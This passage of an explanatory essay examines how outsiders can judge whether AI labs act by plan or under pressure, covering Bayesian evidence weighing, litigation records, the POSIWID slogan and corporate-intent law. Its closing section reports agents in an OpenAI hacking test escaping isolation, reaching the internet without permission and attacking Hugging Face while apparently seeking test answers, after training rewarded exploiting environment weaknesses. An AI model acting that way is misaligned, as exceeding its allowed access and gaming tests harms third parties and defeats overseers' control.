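Nobody knows which row is right for an AI lab. If hidden plans were about as common as corporate fraud, the 10% estimate for fraud would put us between the first two rows. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, suggest that researchers can start with equal odds, try several starting points, or report only the likelihood ratios and let readers choose their own starting odds. Someone who starts at 5% and someone who starts at 50% will still disagree about how likely a plan is, but they can agree that the evidence multiplied the odds of a plan by five.

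The calculation assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that the memo doesn't affect how likely the rival's cut is under either explanation. That would be false if the memo advised waiting until a rival weakened its rules and then following, because the rival's cut would then be about as likely under the plan as under pressure. Its ratio would be about 1, and the probability would stay at about 71%. A more common mistake is to count the same evidence twice. If two newspapers describe one memo and we multiply by ten for each, the odds become 100 to 4, or 96%, although we learned almost nothing from the second article.

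### What the numbers are good for

Fairfield and Charman demonstrate their method on a 2005 Chilean reform, in which the right-wing opposition accepted the end of a tax subsidy that benefited the rich. They argue that the president shamed the opposition into it during an election campaign by linking the subsidy to inequality. One clue is that the governing coalition had considered ending the subsidy several times before and had given up each time because the right resisted.

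They judge this clue about 1,000 times more likely under their explanation than under the explanation that Chile's tradition of cooperation between parties produced the reform, because that tradition had existed all along. But they judge it only about twice as likely under their explanation as under a third explanation, that the right's wealthy supporters had less to lose from the reform by 2005.

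The strength of a clue depends on which rival explanation a plan is compared with. "No plan" is too vague a rival, because it could mean competition, error or internal politics. The hypothetical memo is ten times as likely under a plan as under pressure from competitors, but it might be only twice as likely under a plan as under internal politics, since a faction that wanted to drop the rule could have written it and lost the argument at first.

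The real explanation may also be a mixture. Fairfield and Charman suggest listing the mixtures as separate explanations, such as "mostly a plan, with some pressure" and "mostly pressure, with some planning". In a note added to his article in 2019, Collier accepted that rival explanations don't always exclude each other.

Another rule is to treat a statement as evidence that someone said it, not that it is true. When a lab says that competition forced it to act, the statement barely helps an outsider tell the two explanations apart (the likelihood ratio is close to 1), because a lab with a hidden plan would probably say the same.

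Fairfield and Charman recommend measuring the strength of evidence in decibels, like sound. Ten decibels means that the evidence is ten times as likely under one explanation as under the other. They suggest about 30 decibels, or 1,000 times as likely, as the standard for decisive evidence. The invented memo falls well short of that. They also cite the statistician I. J. Good, who thought the smallest change in belief anyone can reliably measure is about one decibel, roughly the difference between even odds and 5 to 4. The invented case ended at exactly 5 to 4, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

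Fairfield and Charman acknowledge that nobody has a clear procedure for turning documents and interviews into probabilities, and that exact numbers can hide how vague a judgement is. If we thought the memo was only four times as likely under a plan, the final probability would be 33% instead of 56%. They warn that results are especially sensitive to such choices when the evidence is mixed. Their worked example, *Explicit Bayesian Analysis in Qualitative Case Research* (2017), is longer than the article whose argument it tests. They have also found that a day or two of intensive teaching isn't enough to learn the method, and that people's reasoning can get worse before it gets better.

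Other political scientists have questioned whether the method is worth the effort, and *Understanding Bayesianism* defends it. For people arguing about AI labs, the method is probably most useful for finding out where they disagree, a use Fairfield and Charman also value highly. Two people arguing about whether a lab is honest may discover that they agree about the memo and differ only in how suspicious they were to begin with.

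### Questions to ask about a lab

Collier suggests starting with a timeline of events. It also helps to write down what each explanation predicts before looking for more evidence. Van Evera, in *Guide to critical thinking, research, data and theory*, a memo adapted for journalists, warns that nobody can test a theory that fits every possible event. A critic who would take both haste and restraint by a lab as evidence of a plan has such a theory. Five questions are particularly useful.

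**Did someone write down the reason before or after the act?** Ilya Sutskever's email about sharing less research came years before OpenAI began sharing less. Mark Zuckerberg's letter about open models came after the LLaMA leak. An early date isn't enough by itself, because in a large company someone will have suggested almost any course of action. The writer should also have had the power to make the decision, or have received a reply from someone who did.

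**Do private and public statements match?** A mismatch is evidence that executives are concealing something, but it could be a doubt or an embarrassing mistake rather than a long-term goal. If they give each other the same reasons they give the public, a hidden plan is less likely, unless they expected outsiders to read their messages.

An outsider can check whether a lab's conduct changes when its incentives do, but a change can fit either explanation. Meta's retreat from open models, for example, could mean that its leaders had no long-term plan, or only that they found another way to carry it out. A critic who alleges a plan should therefore say what the goal is, and what the lab would do under the new incentives if it still had that goal.

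**Did the company give up money for a later gain?** Immediate rewards can't explain why a company gives up money it could have now. The tobacco companies did this when they agreed not to compete over health. A loss is evidence of a plan only if the leaders expected it. A lab that loses money on every subscription may be trying to drive out its rivals, or it may have set the price too low by mistake. Leaders may also give up money on principle, so a sacrifice is better evidence that they have a long-term goal than that the goal is bad.

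**Do departments act consistently?** If a plan covers the whole firm, it should affect hiring, budgets and lobbying as well as public statements. OpenAI's strategy paper for ChatGPT linked its products to its policy aims, but its president and some of its researchers funded opposing sides in the fight over AI regulation. Neither pattern is conclusive. Departments that all earn bonuses for growth may act consistently without instructions, and a few executives can follow a plan that only they know about even when the departments below them act inconsistently.

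### How the surviving record misleads

All these questions depend on documents and testimony, and what outsiders can see is not a fair sample of what happened in a company.

Litigants choose much of the internal evidence that outsiders see. OpenAI accused Elon Musk of cherry-picking from Greg Brockman's journal. According to The Next Web, its lawyers called the selected entries "staged for maximum misrepresentation" and said Musk's side had taken them from hundreds of pages of reflective personal writing. OpenAI then published longer extracts of its own choosing.

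A damning sentence is weaker evidence of a scheme when someone has searched for it. Suppose that each page of an honest executive's journal has a 1% chance of containing a sentence that looks damning out of context, and each page of a schemer's has a 10% chance. Finding such a sentence on a randomly chosen page would be ten times as likely if the executive were a schemer. But a lawyer who can search 300 pages has about a 95% chance of finding at least one in the honest journal (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) and is almost certain to find one in the schemer's, so the likelihood ratio falls from 10 to about 1.05. This calculation applies to ambiguous remarks. A detailed plan with names and dates is much harder to find in an honest journal, however long the lawyer searches.

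Lawsuits also expose some labs more than others. AI Law Wiki's *AI Litigation Trends Report 2026* (2026) cites a count of 168 AI cases in US federal district courts through early 2026, with OpenAI a defendant in 71 of them (42%). A company that faces more lawsuits gives courts more opportunities to order it to hand over documents, though many of these cases may never reveal internal messages, and some concern narrow questions such as copyright. Settlements can also limit what becomes public. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over its use of copyrighted books, according to Edelson (2026), a law firm that worked on the case for the plaintiffs. The case therefore never went to trial, although a court did unseal some of the company's papers.

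Cautious companies also write less down. In his 2024 antitrust ruling against Google, Judge Amit Mehta objected to "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail". He found that it had trained its employees, rather effectively, not to create "bad" evidence. Google let employees' chats disappear after 24 hours, even once it knew the government was investigating. Above the Law's *Maybe Don't Tweet That Destroying Evidence Subject to Lit Hold Is a Good Idea* (2024) describes an argument that followed. Joe Sims, a former head of antitrust at the law firm Jones Day, wrote that no firm has to create a paper trail for people who may want to attack it. The article agrees but says a company must preserve its records once it knows it is under investigation. Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, pointed out that Google had kept deleting chats for two years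 after its duty to preserve them began.

Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* recounts how two other federal judges have criticised Google's handling of evidence. One of them, James Donato, decided that jurors could assume the missing messages would have hurt Google's case. Edelman also reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, admitted marking emails as legally privileged only to show that they were confidential. Privilege protects requests for legal advice from disclosure.

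A lack of incriminating messages from Google DeepMind would therefore be weak evidence of innocence. But none of this proves that Google had a hidden plan, because any large company that expects lawsuits has an incentive to be careful about what its staff write. Even ordinary minutes may cover the main points of a meeting but omit the discussion that put them in context, according to slides from EGOS (2014), a conference of organisation scholars. The slides recommend adding newspaper accounts, interviews and memoirs.

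One weakness of interviews is that insiders explain themselves after they know how things turned out. Golden (1992), in *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, asked chief executives to describe their firms' current strategies, then asked them two years later what those strategies had been. In 58% of cases, the later account didn't agree with the earlier one. Golden thought the executives might have forgotten or wanted to make their past conduct look better.

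Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997), in *Retrospective reports in organizational research*, re-examined the study and thought the situation was "not so dire", because researchers can use such accounts if they collect them with a reliable measure. Golden (1997), in *Further remarks on retrospective accounts in organizational and strategic management research*, replied that they had left out important parts of his work. Even if Miller, Cardinal and Glick are right, it is risky to rely on a single executive's memory of a motive.

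Insiders are probably more reliable about things other people can check, such as who attended a meeting and when it took place. Holden Karnofsky's account of his year of lobbying inside Anthropic is useful for this reason. The memos and messages he sent that year would be even better evidence, particularly if they included his colleagues' replies.

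## Does intent matter if the outcome is the same?

Executives' motives are hard to establish, so some people judge an organisation by its results instead. Their slogan is "the purpose of a system is what it does" (POSIWID). If they are right, it matters little whether a lab weakened a safeguard as part of a plan, in response to a rival or through confusion.

### A consultant's rule

The slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does" comes from Stafford Beer, a British management consultant. He applied cybernetics, the study of how machines, animals and organisations regulate themselves, to companies and governments. *Anthony Stafford Beer*, a collection of his sayings, traces the sentence to his 1985 book on diagnosing organisations, where he added that it is pointless to claim that a system's purpose is to do "what it constantly fails to do". An encyclopedia article, *The purpose of a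 system is what it does*, gives an example from his earlier writing, in which he concludes that the purpose of the railways is to discourage him from taking the train.

Beer presumably didn't think that any railway manager wanted this. According to Quality Digest, he wrote that a good observer "will impute the purpose of the system from its actions". He was treating the organisation as a black box, recording what it did and setting aside what its managers said it was for. In a lecture in Spain, published as *What is cybernetics?* (2002), he recommended the rule as a better starting point for understanding than people's good intentions, and used this way it doesn't accuse anyone of anything.

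The technology writer Anil Dash goes further in *Systems* (2024). He advises observers to assume that "the machine is never broken" and that its results are exactly what it was designed to produce. He says the system is working correctly when American jails hold innocent people in deadly conditions because they can't afford bail. Dash wants to encourage reform. He thinks people who believe an institution is supposed to do good will keep supporting it while it does harm, when they should be pressing those in charge to change it or replacing it. But the word "designed" implies a designer, which Beer's black box did not need.

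### The hospital and the bus

In 2025 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander attacked the slogan with some deliberately silly examples. A cancer hospital tries to cure everyone but cures only about two-thirds of its patients because cancer is hard to cure, yet the slogan implies that its purpose is to cure two-thirds of them. By the same logic, the purpose of New York's buses is to emit carbon dioxide, because they emit billions of pounds of it as a side effect of moving people around. Alexander also looked at how people used the slogan on social media and found that when they gave an example, they usually picked a system's worst effect and declared it the real goal.

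Many readers defended the slogan, and Alexander answered them in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*. One reader pointed out that Beer's clients could protect a failing system for years by repeating what it was meant to do. The reader argued that someone who knows the results and carries on has accepted them, like a man who gets a new shelter cat every time coyotes eat his old one, in effect feeding shelter cats to coyotes. Another reader thought the slogan meant only that a system reliably produces a result "just as if it were designed to do so", a warning that small repairs won't help.

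Leah Libresco Sargeant offered a test based on the Catholic principle of double effect, which allows some acts with bad side effects if the person doesn't intend those effects. She asked whether the system would switch to a way of doing the good without the bad if it could, as the cancer hospital obviously would.

Alexander liked the test but saw a difficulty. Suppose a charity could help the poor just as much without paying its chief executive. The board, staff and donors might gladly switch, but the chief executive would refuse. If the charity's conduct is a compromise among all these people, it's unclear what "the charity" would do. The same difficulty arises at OpenAI, where the president and some researchers funded opposite sides of a political campaign.

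He agrees that people should consider a hidden purpose when a system keeps failing and nobody changes it, but he objects that the slogan treats this as the only possible explanation. His best argument is that knowing what a system is trying to do helps predict its behaviour, even when it falls short. If someone showed the hospital a cheap way to cure more patients, it would probably adopt it. If its cure rate were about to rise to 70% and someone proposed a way to bring it back down to 66%, the hospital would fire that person. Iran's intelligence service keeps failing to stop Israel from infiltrating the country's nuclear programme, but if we assume it is trying to, we can still predict that it will question security staff and intercept Israeli messages.

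This argument works well because nobody seriously doubts the hospital's aim, whereas an AI lab's stated aim is often in dispute. OpenAI's early image of openness would have been a poor guide to its later conduct, and Ilya Sutskever's private email about sharing less would have been a much better one. Alexander's examples are a good reason to ask which aim best predicts a lab's behaviour, but they don't show that it will be the one in the mission statement.

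### Sincere people in a power-seeking lab

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, is cynical about the labs but generous about their employees. In an essay from early 2026, Ruthenis describes a frontier lab as a monster that pursues power, with some shallow instincts towards safety. Ruthenis argues that the staff, and possibly the leaders, sincerely care about safety and spend large sums on it, but that whenever safety seriously conflicts with the lab's power, the lab bends or drops its principles, and the people inside either justify this or leave. One of the essay's examples is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which did not receive the computing power the company had promised it.

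Ruthenis claims only that outsiders will make accurate predictions if they treat safety research as a way to keep employees happy and improve the lab's image. Nobody has to actually think of it that way. This is close to Beer's rule, but it adds a forecast that could turn out to be wrong.

One commenter, who defended doing safety work inside a lab, thought labs guard their time more closely than their computing power. In this view, managers hate it when a safety review delays a release, but they mind giving 5% of the lab's computing power to alignment much less, and that share could support a lot of good research. Another replied that a safety team that never delays anything only protects the lab's public image. The two disagree about whether such safety work is worthwhile, but both expect labs to give up computing power more readily than time.

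Ruthenis asked whether any lab in the previous four years had made a real sacrifice for safety that didn't predictably improve its image, funding or products, and could think only of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. There are now two more candidates, Anthropic's delay in training its next models and OpenAI's pause in September. Both labs gave up time. A defender of the theory could point out that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. But if every sacrifice that later benefits a lab counts as a pursuit of power, hardly anything could refute the theory. Ruthenis's question rules out only sacrifices with predictable benefits, so a defender has to show that the lab could have expected the benefit.

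### Predicting what a lab will do next

Suppose two labs each test new models for ten days. One does so because its rivals do, and the other because its leaders are determined to be first no matter what. An observer who looks only at what the labs do would expect the same from both. Then lawmakers require 30 days of testing before any major release. The first lab complies without much trouble, since its rivals now have to wait too, but the second avoids the rule by calling its major releases minor updates.

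Volkswagen's engineers behaved like the second lab when they made their software better at recognising emissions tests. But a workaround doesn't prove that a company had a plan, because ordinary competition will also push companies to look for loopholes if customers still reward the fastest lab. Stronger evidence of a plan would be a lab that kept pursuing the old goal after the reward for it disappeared.

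### Choosing a remedy

If the trouble comes from what particular people want, replacing them can solve it. Alexander mentions that British intelligence did badly against communism in the 1940s and 1950s partly because some of its staff, including some leaders, were Soviet spies, and that it improved once they were gone. But if the trouble comes from incentives, a new leader will soon be under the same pressure. If OpenAI's board had succeeded in removing Sam Altman, his successor would still have needed enormous amounts of computing power and faced competition from Google.

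Justin Cappos, a computer scientist quoted in NYU's *What Went Wrong*, thinks competition gives AI companies little incentive to adopt safety controls on their own. He calls this "the fundamental dilemma". As in the race between two labs, a rule that applies to everyone could help, and so could making labs pay for the harm they cause.

Fines need to be larger when labs are less likely to be caught. If a lab gains $30 million by skipping a test and regulators catch one such case in three, the fine must exceed $90 million to make skipping unprofitable on average. A fine that large should deter a company that is weighing costs, but it may not deter a leader who believes that the first company to build superintelligence will shape the future, because no realistic fine would outweigh the chance to do that.

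Outside inspectors who can see the tests and stop a release are useful whether incentives or strategic intent explain a lab's behavior, provided that the lab can't mislead them. Regulators who can't tell which explanation is right therefore have a reason to start with inspection and to be slower to choose remedies that depend on guessing the motive correctly.

### Blame without a plan

People can deserve blame without having a long-term plan. The Model Penal Code, which has influenced American criminal law, distinguishes four states of mind. People act purposely if they want the result, and knowingly if they are practically certain that it will happen. They are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if they should have noticed such a risk but didn't. Only acting purposely resembles having a plan, and a person can form that purpose seconds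 before acting.

In civil cases, American judges sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a lab could spend $2 million to isolate its tests better, and that otherwise there is a 5% chance that its AI agents will escape and do $100 million of damage. The expected loss is $5 million, so the lab is negligent if it doesn't spend the $2 million, even if everyone there had good intentions.

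Intent still affects how much blame people deserve. The same death can be murder, manslaughter or an accident, depending on the state of mind of the person who caused it. Anyone who thinks only results matter would have to give up these distinctions, along with a good reason for treating an honest mistake more leniently than a fraud.

### Can a company know or intend anything?

All these categories describe a person's state of mind, and a company doesn't have a mind in the ordinary sense. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can nonetheless have beliefs and goals of its own, which may differ from its members'. A vote shows how this can happen. Suppose a lab's rule is to delay a release if and only if the model is dangerous and its safeguards are too weak, and three directors disagree about whether those conditions are met.

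| | Is the model dangerous? | Are the safeguards too weak? | Should the lab delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote only on whether to delay, they release the model by two votes to one. If they vote on the first two questions and then apply the rule, they delay it, although two of the three think they shouldn't.

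Now suppose the directors vote on all three questions and release the model. Anyone who read the minutes could accurately accuse the board of deciding that the model was dangerous and badly protected, then releasing it anyway. But neither director who voted for the release believed both things, so it would be wrong to conclude that either acted cynically.

List and Pettit show that majority voting can't guarantee consistent views on connected questions. To act consistently, a group must therefore sometimes adopt a position that most of its members reject. They think a group can deserve blame if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand what is at stake and has control over what it does. The group's blame is in addition to any its members deserve, so executives can't use it as an excuse.

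Pettit illustrates what goes wrong otherwise with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found the company "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. The manslaughter case against it still collapsed, because prosecutors couldn't show that any sufficiently senior person was guilty. In 2007 Parliament made it an offence for a company to cause a death through gross failures in how its senior management runs it.

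American courts deal with divided knowledge through the collective knowledge doctrine. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once. The bank was required to report cash withdrawals of that size but didn't. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, then the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that corporations divide up their knowledge, so their knowledge of an operation is the sum of the pieces.

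Pooling employees' knowledge prevents a company from escaping the law by keeping its departments apart, which is one form of strategic ignorance. But it can also make a company guilty when none of its employees is. In 2010, the D.C. Circuit refused to let the government combine what different employees knew to prove that the contractor Science Applications International Corporation had knowingly made false claims. The same court had expressed similar doubts in the tobacco case. Even in the 1987 case, pooled knowledge wasn't enough to convict the bank, because the jury also had to find that it had broken the law wilfully. Pooled knowledge can show what a company had the means to know, but it can't establish an intention that nobody had.

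### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's accident in July 2026 raises all these questions. The company was testing how well its models could hack when the AI agents it was using escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

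California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He blames a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. Bonta uses this mundane explanation to accuse the company, without claiming that anybody there planned the attack.

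He alleges that OpenAI intentionally removes or leaves out safeguards when it experiments with its models. There can be a good reason for this, since testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. Like Knobe's chairman, who knew about the environmental harm but wasn't aiming at it, OpenAI may have chosen a dangerous setup without wanting the result.

The timing of the warnings matters more for blame. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's technical report. About a month before a security alert on 27 June, an internal team had seen agents getting onto the internet without permission. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their environment, which may have encouraged this behaviour without anyone intending it. The staff who handled the June alert decided that the test didn't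 need to stop.

Bonta writes that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. People who understood a warning and ignored it may have been reckless, while people who missed it were at most negligent. The team that saw the agents online and the staff who received the June alert may have been different people, each with only part of the information. If a court pooled their knowledge, as in the Bank of New England case, OpenAI would have known a great deal by the end of June. If the court instead required that one person understood the danger, the plaintiff would need internal messages showing who told whom. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a separate suit by a nonprofit accuses OpenAI of knowing that hundreds of agents were out of control.

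California may not have to prove intent to win. Its case rests on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which can hold a business liable for statements likely to deceive the public, even if it didn't mean to deceive anyone. Bonta says OpenAI told the public its tests were under strict control. According to Xinhua, he also alleges that the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

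OpenAI acknowledged in its report that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. That caution is reasonable, because warnings look clearer after a disaster. But hindsight is a better defence for not foreseeing an attack on this scale than for not foreseeing an escape, because OpenAI's own staff had already seen an escape.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated constructively with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta disputes the claim of cooperation, saying that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

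Pusateri also argues that California is singling out OpenAI for a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified, as quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing. This supports the view that the cause is common to the industry rather than specific to OpenAI's leaders, but it is a weaker defence against blame. In a 1932 case, two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tugs carried proper radios at the time, but Judge Hand's court still held the owners responsible, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

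If the cause is common to the industry, punishing one company will solve only part of the problem, and the fines California wants may be small. It is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the fines would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If the court counted every misled customer, the total could be far larger. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices, and wants a judge to order it to change how it works. These orders could affect OpenAI's conduct much more than a small fine, but they would not bind its rivals.

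European law covers more companies but may not apply to this kind of accident. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents and keep their systems secure. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that these duties begin when a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible for the break-in was an internal research model that it had never released.
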